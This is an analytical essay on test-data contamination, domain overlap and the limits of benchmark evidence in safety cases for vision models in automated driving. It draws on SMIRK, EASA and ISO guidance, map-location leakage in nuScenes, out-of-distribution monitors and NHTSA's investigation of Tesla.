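| AMLAS stage | What it settles | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which component the case covers | The pedestrian recognition component |
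| 2. Requirements | What the component must do | Perform as required in every situation within the ODD |
| 3. Data | Which data the developer needs | Pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| 4. Learning | Whether the trained model looks good enough | A check on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Whether the model meets its requirements | A test on data that had no influence on training |
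| 6. Deployment | Whether the whole system works | Braking tests in the simulator |

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the full process yields 34 pieces of evidence. All of them refer to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

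Borg and colleagues generated the images by simulating eight people, who each walked 616 paths at different speeds, angles and distances. They trained the network on three of the people, used two for internal tests and kept the other three, including a child and a construction worker, for verification. Splitting by person matters because the simulator saved ten images a second. Someone walking at one metre per second moves only ten centimetres between images, so a random split would have put near-copies of many test images into the training set.

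The split removes near-copies but leaves plenty of domain overlap. All three sets show the same kind of road in the same simulator and weather, and the people in them walk along the same paths. A developer making a claim about that road and weather wants this overlap. One of SMIRK's data requirements is that the images include the complete range of environmental factors in the ODD.

The overlap is less desirable for objects that are not pedestrians. Borg and colleagues used cylinders in development, spheres and cones in internal tests, and cubes and pyramids for verification. If a system developed with cylinders rejects a cube, that is some evidence that it can reject new objects, but all five are plain shapes from the same simulator. A deer or a rolling suitcase would be a much harder test. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated negative examples as a lesson of the project.

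### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning cases where a car behaves dangerously although nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system misreads a scene. According to Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. They then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those they have not found. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

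Any unknown scenario that developers find becomes a known one. Suppose they discover that a car's perception system misses pedestrians in fog, and they add foggy images to the training data. This is a sensible repair, but afterward a fog test can't show how the system handles conditions its developers missed.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is more directly about machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which is a step short of a full standard, and it applies to safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk", and it includes a clause on data. According to LHP, an automotive engineering company, the document distinguishes training, validation and test data from data that the system meets in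 use and data collected for monitoring after release. The test data are used to estimate performance and generalisation. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an assurance argument for an object detector.

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says developers should keep training, validation and test sets separate, with particular attention to the independence of the test set. EASA expects strict independence for highly critical functions but says it could accept some shared data for less critical ones.

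EASA also wants developers to show that each dataset covers the ODD. One method is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. For example, four bands of visibility and three levels of light would give 12 boxes, and an empty box for dense fog at night would reveal a gap. At a later stage, developers should evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. They should also design the system to monitor whether its inputs remain within the ODD. This monitoring limits what the system needs to handle unaided but does not show that it can handle anything new.

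Issue 02 is guidance, and the binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for an aviation conference that September, EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and Issue 03 as proposals. It also suggested that authorities ask whether validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

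### Two claims that need different evidence

Under these standards, training data should resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible (coverage), and test data should be independent of the training data (independence). The apparent conflict between these goals mostly disappears if one separates two claims that a developer might make. This separation is based on what test scores can support and does not come from the standards themselves.

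The first claim is that the system performs well within its specified operational design domain (ODD). To support it, the developer needs test images that represent the ODD and that the model has not memorised. Copies of test images in the training data undermine this evidence because the car will encounter new scenes. Other training images from the same domain do not undermine it, since a developer whose ODD includes rain, for example, should train on images of rain.

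The second claim is that the system copes with conditions that nobody foresaw. No one can test this directly, because someone has to think of a condition before testing it. The developer has to use a stand-in, a condition absent from the model's training data, and argue that success on it makes success on other new conditions more likely. Copies of test samples in the training data undermine this argument, and so does any substantial training on the stand-in's domain, because the condition is then no longer new to the model.

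A safety case that makes the first claim can hardly avoid the second, even if the developer never states it. The ODD defines where the system may operate, but it is too short a description to cover everything the system might encounter there. A car whose ODD specifies "clear daytime weather" can meet a pedestrian in a carnival costume or a person carrying a mattress without leaving that ODD. SOTIF includes a search for unknown hazards for this reason.

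Web-scale training may make the second claim less important for some uses, because a model that has trained on nearly everything will rarely meet anything new. For those uses, the developer should rely on evidence of coverage, such as counts of training images for each condition and test results within each. A high score on drawings or fog would show that the training data covered them, but would be little evidence of how the model handles conditions missing from that data.

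### A worked example with fog

Suppose that a pedestrian detector trained on 50,000 foggy images, among many others, and then finds 90% of the pedestrians in a fog test. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A check reveals that 20% of the test images have near-copies in the training data. The detector finds 98% of pedestrians in those images and 88% in the rest, which gives the overall score:

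0.20 × 98% + 0.80 × 88% = 90%

If the ODD includes fog, the relevant figure is closer to 88%. This two-point correction raises the share of missed pedestrians from 10% to 12%, an increase of a fifth. The 50,000 foggy images need no correction, but they should cover the right kinds of fog, since 50,000 pictures of thin morning mist would teach the model little about dense fog at night. They should also include pedestrians, because Kempf and colleagues' results on sketches suggest that foggy images showing only vehicles might not help the detector find pedestrians and could even make it worse at finding them.

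Suppose the ODD excludes fog, and the developer cites the fog test as evidence that the detector can handle unexpected weather. Neither 90% nor 88% supports this claim, because the detector's training data included fog. The developer would need to train a second detector on the same number of images, none of them with fog. If it found 60% of the pedestrians in the uncopied test images, the ratio of its score to the first detector's would be 60/88, or about 0.68. The 60% would better indicate how this kind of detector performs in weather missing from its training data, though smoke or low sun might affect it quite differently.

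Another claim falls between these two. A car whose ODD excludes fog may still drive into a fog bank, and its developer may want to show that it would keep detecting pedestrians until it could stop. The 88% figure is again the right one, because the developer foresaw fog and used the training images to prepare for it, even though fog lies outside the ODD. The right figure therefore depends on whether the developer wants to draw a conclusion about the tested condition or about other conditions.

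| What the fog score should show | Copies of test images in training | Other foggy images in training |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works in fog, which is in its ODD | Inflate the score | Wanted coverage |
| The detector still works if the car meets fog outside its ODD | Inflate the score | Useful preparation |
| The detector copes with conditions that nobody foresaw | Inflate the score | Inflate the score |

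### A leak in driving data

It can be hard to decide what counts as a copy in real driving data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) studies online mapping, in which a car's software draws a map of nearby lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from its current camera images and sometimes laser scans. The software has no stored map, so it should work on roads it has never visited.

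Most researchers trained and tested such software on two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. NuScenes has 1,000 drives covering about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 annotated drives covering 17 km² of six American cities. Their makers mainly wanted to study moving objects, so they put different drives into the training and test sets to stop the same car from appearing in the same position in both. But the vehicles that collected the data drove down many streets repeatedly, so the same street can appear in both sets.

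Lilja and colleagues measured how many evaluation samples lay within five metres of a training sample. They then split the data by location into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, keeping a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each part. For nuScenes, they also checked that weather and time of day remained balanced.

| Dataset | Set | Within 5 m of a training sample, original split | Within 5 m, new split |
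|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Validation | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| nuScenes | Test | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | Validation | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Argoverse 2 | Test | 41.9% | 0.0% |

They retrained existing methods on the new split and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when predicted lines lie close to the true ones, with distance limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. In a harder version, they held out whole areas and averaged the results over several choices of area. The table gives the scores of two camera-only methods.

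| Dataset | Method | Original split | New split | Whole areas held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| nuScenes | StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| Argoverse 2 | StreamMapNet | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

On nuScenes, both methods lost more than 60% of their score. Every method Lilja and colleagues tested did worse on the new splits, with average drops of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. Even with laser scans added, MapTRv2 fell from 65.8 to 20.1 on nuScenes.

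The new split changes both the training and test locations, so part of a drop in score could come from harder test streets. Several other results suggest that memorised places are the main cause. NuScenes contains many more images than researchers usually train on, and Lilja and colleagues retrained MapTRv2 with four times as many samples from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, which tests on the same streets, but by at most 0.7 on the new one. By contrast, adding the validation areas enlarged the training set by only about a fifth, yet raised the test score on the new split from 26.2 to 28.7.

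Some individual predictions are even stronger evidence. A method trained on the original nuScenes split correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. When trained on the new split, it drew neither. Lilja and colleagues are more cautious about a similar example from Argoverse 2, because the model may have inferred a hidden divider from the width of the road.

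The leak also affected design choices. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task had seemed to help considerably on the original nuScenes split, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain on the new one. The methods' ranking stayed largely the same, though, so the old split was more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring their performance.

### Copies of places

This leak does not fit exactly into either kind of contamination. The test images differ from the training images, since a different drive has different traffic and perhaps different weather, but the correct answer is almost the same. Moving three metres down the road only shifts the map by three metres, and the model can use buildings and signs in the images to recall the right map. In this respect, the leak resembles the reworded questions in Spiesberger and colleagues' language benchmarks, which look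 new but have the same solutions as the originals.

When a paper claims that a system can map unfamiliar roads, places that appear in both the training and test sets are best treated as sample contamination. The same split may be adequate for testing car detection, because cars move between drives. Whether a dataset contains copies therefore depends on the task, and an image-similarity search alone could miss the overlap that matters for that task.

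Results on held-out areas give a rough idea of the effect of domain overlap. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 loses 10.1 points when the test streets are new and another 9.7 when whole cities are new. The second loss is relevant only to developers who plan to launch in a new city. The nuScenes figures are less informative because the held-out areas are districts of Singapore and the training data always include at least one other Singapore district.

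The choice of ODD can also change how one sees the first loss. A taxi service that operates only on the streets in its training data could argue that memorising them is coverage, and that the original score is the right one. This is partly fair, but a system retrieving a stored map might confidently draw the old layout after roadworks. A suitable test would include streets that had changed since the training drives. EASA's guidance covers a similar situation in aviation. If a function approved for one airport needs approval for another, the developer must again collect data for the changed ODD and keep the test set independent.

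### What developers can know about a pretrained model

The SMIRK team generated all its own images, and users of nuScenes can look up where each image was taken. A developer who starts from a pretrained vision model often knows much less about the images it was trained on. For example, Meta described how it selected the training images for DINOv2 but released the model without them.

Oquab and colleagues built LVD-142M, a set of 142 million images, by searching a pool of 1.2 billion web images for ones similar to those in established datasets, including ImageNet and Google Landmarks (*DINOv2*, 2023). When a dataset was large, they typically took the four nearest neighbours of each of its images. They also removed near-duplicates of the test and validation images in every benchmark they used. The network that measured similarity had been trained on ImageNet, according to *Securing Self-supervised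 Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), so its similarity scores probably reflect what matters in ImageNet photographs.

This procedure reduces sample contamination but increases domain overlap by design. The search finds web images that resemble ImageNet's, and the filter then removes those that are almost identical to test images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes LVD-142M as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks". Training on it prepares a model well for those tasks, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how the model will perform on unfamiliar kinds of images. However, a model can score highly on ImageNet without such close selection. The same paper reports 86.0% for a network that learned from two billion less curated web images, with a simple classifier trained on top.

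Later models follow the same approach at different scales. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) puts DINOv3's training set at 1.689 billion images, selected from about 17 billion. The paper's own model trained on 161 million images, about 143 million of them found by a similarity search over two billion web images. The rest came directly from established datasets, including 1.46 million images from Mapillary-SLS, a collection of street-level photographs. Someone building a driving system on this model therefore knows that it trained on street scenes, but not how many of them show fog.

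Outsiders sometimes try to infer what a model has not trained on. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) argues that DINOv2 probably trained on few or no medical images, because its makers searched for pictures similar to natural photographs. This is plausible for X-rays, which look nothing like those photographs. The reasoning would not work for fog, because a photograph of a foggy street could easily be among the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a clear one.

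EASA's guidance only partly fills this gap. Under it, a developer should check before reusing a model that its original ODD is compatible with the new one and that adequate technical documentation exists. If the developer uses an off-the-shelf model unchanged, they prepare only a test set, so the objective of creating three independent datasets no longer applies. The general data quality requirements still apply to the test set, but the developer cannot confirm that it is independent of training data they have never seen. If the developer trains the model further, the objective applies again, though it seems to cover the new data and not the pretraining images.

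Developers can rule out exact copies of test images in a model's pretraining data by recording new images after the model's release and keeping them private. The pretraining data may still include older pictures of the same streets, but DINOv2 was trained without labels or maps, so it could not have learned the answers the way the nuScenes models did. The greater risk is in the developers' own training data, which they can check for repeated places and neighbouring video frames.

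Domain overlap is harder to deal with. The developer would need to know that LVD-142M contained no, or almost no, foggy scenes before presenting a DINOv2-based detector's score on new photographs of fog as evidence about unforeseen conditions. Only someone with access to the LVD-142M images could check this, and removing the foggy ones would mean repeating the pretraining.

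## How far a corrected score supports a claim about a deployed system

If a developer removes the copied test images and retrains a vision model without the test domain, the corrected score estimates how accurately that model names the objects in one collection of pictures. A safety case needs a claim about how often a vehicle will hurt someone. Inferring this from the score requires several assumptions, and correcting for contamination does little to support them.

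### The retrained model and the deployed one

The corrected score comes from a model that nobody will deploy, like the detector trained without fog in the earlier example. To use the score as evidence about unforeseen conditions, the developer has to assume that the product would perform about as well in conditions missing from its own training data as the test model did in fog. This assumption is plausible if the same team trained both models in the same way on otherwise similar data. But no one can check it directly, because nobody has a list of the conditions missing from the product's data.

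Developers widen the gap when they later fine-tune a pretrained network on road scenes, compress it to run on a car's processor and replace it in software updates. In November 2026, for example, Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a new vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into features, "trained on millions of internet videos". By Tesla's own figure, it improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. The problem of unknown web data therefore now applies to a system on public roads, and any correction made for an earlier encoder would have to be worked out again for this one.

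### From naming an object to braking in time

On ImageNet-Sketch, LAION-C and similar tests, a model names the main object in a single picture. A car's software has to find every relevant object in a wide scene, estimate its distance, track it between images and decide whether to brake. If the software mistakes a bus for a lorry, it makes a classification error but would still brake correctly.

A detector in a deployed car also has to find pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. A detector that first finds a pedestrian at 50 metres leaves enough room, but one that first finds the same pedestrian at 30 metres does not. Both detectors could have the same accuracy over a set of test images, depending on how many show pedestrians at each distance.

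### Which conditions and which errors count

Test sets rarely contain conditions in the proportions that a car meets them. If w_c is the share of driving in condition c and m_c is the share of objects that the detector misses there, the miss rate in use is

m = Σ w_c m_c

Suppose a car's detector misses 1% of objects in clear weather, 4% in rain and 20% in fog (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). On a test with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images, it misses 8.3%. If the car spends 95% of its time in clear weather, 4.5% in rain and 0.5% in fog, the detector misses 1.2% in use. The test overstates the average miss rate, but the average does not show that fog accounts for 8% of the misses in only 0.5% of the driving. A developer can use weather records to estimate how much driving happens in each foreseen condition, but there are no such records for conditions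 that nobody thought of.

Average accuracy also counts every error equally. If 9,500 of 10,000 objects are vehicles and 500 are pedestrians, a detector that misses 2% of each group misses 190 vehicles and 10 pedestrians. Another that misses 1% of the vehicles and 21% of the pedestrians misses 95 vehicles and 105 pedestrians. Both are 98% accurate, but the second misses more than ten times as many pedestrians. Detecting things that aren't there can also be dangerous, if it makes the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

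### What a perfect score would prove

Even if a test matched the conditions of use exactly, its size would limit what it could prove. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

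LAION-C's 131,040 images come from only 4,368 photographs, each distorted in 30 ways. A model that cannot recognise an oddly shaped chair in one version will probably fail on many of the others, so the versions are not independent tests. A perfect score on 131,040 independent images would put the failure rate below 2.3 in 100,000, but on 4,368 it would still allow about 7 errors in 10,000. A camera system that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 an hour, so with 7 errors in 10,000 frames it would make about 25 errors an hour.

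The true information content lies somewhere between the two counts. A standard approximation for k related images per photograph is

n_eff = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of images and ρ is the correlation between errors on versions of the same photograph. If ρ were 0.5, LAION-C would be worth about 8,500 independent images, and a perfect score would allow about 13 errors an hour. No model is close to perfect on LAION-C, so these figures only show how little a test of this size could establish.

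Support for a claim about unforeseen conditions depends on the number of conditions tested, not the number of photographs. LAION-C samples six new conditions. Even if these were a random sample of all the conditions a car might meet, and a model passed all six, the exact bound would still allow failure in 39% of conditions. The six are not a random sample. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) faced the same difficulty in *In or Out?* when they chose unfamiliar objects for a test set, and they note that nobody can sample at random from the concepts that might turn up in use.

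The figure of 25 errors an hour is not an accident rate either. Frame errors cluster because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one usually hides them in the next. Tracking software can carry an object across a gap of a tenth of a second, so 25 missed frames spread over an hour might do no harm, but 25 in a row last 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 49 metres. Many misses also involve objects that the car would never hit, such as a parked van on the far side of the road. To estimate hazards from frame errors, a developer needs data on how long misses last and where the missed objects are.

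Researchers worked out the limits of this kind of testing long before modern image classifiers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that confirming the failure rates required of life-critical software would take far too much testing. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, which is typical of critical aircraft functions, the 3/n rule requires three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. If an assessor starts with no strong beliefs and sees a system run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about even.

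Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans' driving led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. A major software update during that time would make it doubtful that the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

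Safety claims are still possible given these results, but most of the support for a very low failure rate must come from something other than counting successes, such as simple rules that limit what the software can do, independent sensors, and analysis of how the system could fail.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over

Some evidence suggests that a model with a better corrected score will also perform better in use. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, across many models, accuracy on ordinary test data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The relationship broke down for some synthetic corruptions and for microscope images of tissue from a new hospital. Where it holds, the more accurate of two models will usually still be more accurate after the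 shift, though both may do much worse than before.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* They fine-tuned models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. This is reasonably consistent with the results of Miller and colleagues, who mostly compared tests of the same task under different conditions, whereas Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also changed the task. Going from LAION-C to a car's perception system changes both the task and the conditions.

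The evidence from driving is also mixed. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared models' errors on recorded driving data with how well the same models drove in a simulator. Models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in their driving, although a better choice of test data and error measure improved the correlation between error and driving performance. Lilja and colleagues' mapping results give more support to using benchmarks to compare methods, since the methods' ranking stayed largely the same on unfamiliar streets. But they also tested on recorded data, and did not measure whether a better map prevented crashes.

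### Where corrected benchmarks help

A corrected benchmark best supports comparisons between candidate models. If two networks classify the same images, much of what is unrealistic about those images affects both. Li and colleagues chose the size of LAION-C so that a 3% difference between models would be statistically significant. This seems right even if only the 4,368 source photographs are counted, since the difference between two accuracies near 50%, each from that many independent images, has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

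The LAION-C paper also argues that its benchmark separates models better than older ones do, citing a standard deviation in accuracy of about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% for other benchmarks. This comparison is less convincing because the nine models were evaluated at all five distortion strengths, so part of the spread may come from the difference between weak and strong distortions. The spread between models at the same strength would be a fairer measure.

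Corrected scores can also disprove a claim of generality, which takes much less evidence than proving one. If a detector misses 20 pedestrians in 100 independent foggy scenes, its miss rate in scenes like these is almost certainly above 10%, which is enough to reject a claim of 1%.

*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists a company post saying that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Tesla based this on the size of its fleet, which it said drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. NHTSA asked whether the statement matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. A large fleet is a good argument for coverage, but it doesn't show how the system handles a scenario missing from the data. Tesla could test that by, for example, training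 an encoder without scenes of airborne dust and measuring how much worse it performs on them.

A third use is to find conditions that the ODD should exclude. The developer compares accuracy on a condition with and without that condition in the training data:

| With the condition in training | Without it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Consider keeping it in the ODD; the model may tolerate similar gaps |
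| High | Low | Keep it only if the training data cover it well, and treat similar gaps as hazards |
| Low | Low | Exclude it, or add a sensor that does not depend on the camera |

LAION-C has examples of the last two rows. Training on the distortions fixed most errors on the strongest Vertical Lines images but few on the strongest Stickers images. More training data would probably not fix a camera's errors in conditions like those in the Stickers images. What counts as "high" depends on the hazard, and the final decision should be based on images from the actual camera.

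### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If a developer cannot show that a model handles every new condition, the system can try to notice when it meets one. A runtime monitor does this in three steps:

1. Compute a score for how familiar each input looks.
2. Compare it with a threshold chosen on familiar data.
3. If the input falls on the wrong side, slow down, alert the driver or refuse to make a prediction.

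The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability. A classifier that gives "lorry" 97% is probably looking at something familiar, while one whose best guess gets 20% may not be. Another method uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = min over c of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

where z is the feature vector of input x, μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ describes how features vary within classes. A large distance means that the input is unlike every class in the training data.

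Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. In a car that processes ten frames a second, the other 5% would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. The car therefore needs a more lenient threshold, or a rule that requires several suspicious frames in a row. These changes let more unfamiliar inputs through or delay the response.

Failure rates can be multiplied only if the detector and the monitor fail independently. In that case, if the detector fails on 10% of unfamiliar scenes and the monitor misses 10% of them, the combined rate would be 1%. A monitor based on the classifier's own confidence is unlikely to fail independently, because an image that makes the classifier confidently wrong causes both to fail. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, arguing that testing could not confirm independence at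 the very low failure rates required.

### Familiar objects in the monitors' tests

To test a monitor, researchers give it familiar and unfamiliar images and count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. The test fails if the unfamiliar set contains familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 12 sets used to test ImageNet monitors. Of the images they could judge, 59.5% from Places and 57.0% from Species showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The cleanest sets were a collection of iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%).

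Some of the overlap comes from similar labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

A perfect monitor would accept all the contaminated images, and the test would count each one as a mistake. On Species, it would seem to fail 57% of the time. These scoring errors also favour weaker models. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was marked wrong for its confidence. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing and got credit for rejecting the image.

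When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from the Species sample, the measured error rate fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis method and 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability. The contamination had made both methods look worse than they were and partly hidden the difference between them.

Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand. On it, many methods did not consistently improve on maximum softmax probability. They also made simple artificial images to imitate problems such as a camera failure. Surprisingly many monitors did not reject these images, particularly monitors that worked well on natural photographs. That is a serious weakness for a car, where a faulty camera is more likely than an unknown animal species.

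NINCO fixes the labels but measures only one kind of unfamiliarity. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as out-of-distribution if it contains no object from ImageNet's classes, so a sketch of a dog and a photo of a lorry in thick fog both count as in-distribution. A monitor could therefore score perfectly on NINCO even if it never responds to fog.

Domain contamination may also affect monitors. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps, and that the type of pretraining matters a lot. A network pretrained on web images may separate an unusual plant from ImageNet's classes because it was trained on pictures of that plant. Its score would then overstate how well it detects objects absent from its pretraining data. Testing this would require retraining the monitor's network without images of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, as Mayilvahanan and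 colleagues retrained CLIP without drawings.

Monitors for road scenes work on individual pixels so they can mark an unknown object in an otherwise ordinary view. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compiled results on RoadAnomaly, which has 60 images of unusual objects on roads, and on ADE-OoD, which uses more general photographs. Average precision measures how well a method ranks unknown pixels above familiar ones (100 is best). The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar pixels a method flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

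| Method | Average precision, RoadAnomaly | False alarms, RoadAnomaly | Average precision, ADE-OoD | False alarms, ADE-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 90.28 | 4.92% | 66.82 | 82.42% |
| DOoD | 89.10 | 8.80% | 63.03 | 36.50% |
| cDNP | 85.60 | 9.80% | 62.35 | 39.20% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.70 | 13.45% | 18.23 | 86.53% |
| InternImage-L, from Nayal and colleagues | 50.02 | 61.55% | 48.77 | 69.36% |

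RbA has the best average precision on both sets, but its false-alarm rate goes from the lowest of the five on RoadAnomaly to the second highest on the other set. A developer who chose it for its low rate on RoadAnomaly could find that rate much higher elsewhere. With only sixty images, even a monitor that found the unknown object in every one could still miss about 5% of such objects, by the 3/n rule. Counting pixels can also hide missed small objects, since a method can catch 95% of the unknown pixels by finding only the large objects.

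### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's degradation detection system, a monitor in everyday use, should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA wrote, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla has been developing an update since June 2024, and its analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering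 analysis.

This step means that NHTSA has enough information to suggest that a problem may be real and significant, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains, but it is not a finding of a defect. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA still called the problem an "alleged defect". On the same day, it closed a separate 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles because the demonstrated hazard was low, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported. The visibility case appears to be still open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, describes it in the present tense and says that it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

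The nine crashes can't provide a failure rate. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a failure rate for poor visibility would require the distance driven in those conditions. The published documents also don't establish whether the cause was missing training data, a badly set threshold, the limits of cameras or something else, and they give no indication that benchmark contamination played any part.

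Some of NHTSA's questions resemble those a safety assessor would ask about a benchmark score. It has asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked why Tesla changed a warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, since a correct alert is of little use if the driver does not notice it. For two versions of the visibility monitor, it has requested the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each, and counts of correct and incorrect detections.

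Those numbers would show how well the data cover the conditions in the crashes. To judge whether the test was independent, NHTSA would also need to know whether test frames came from the same drives or places as training frames, but the dataset questions do not include this. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Outsiders may not learn much from it, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line.
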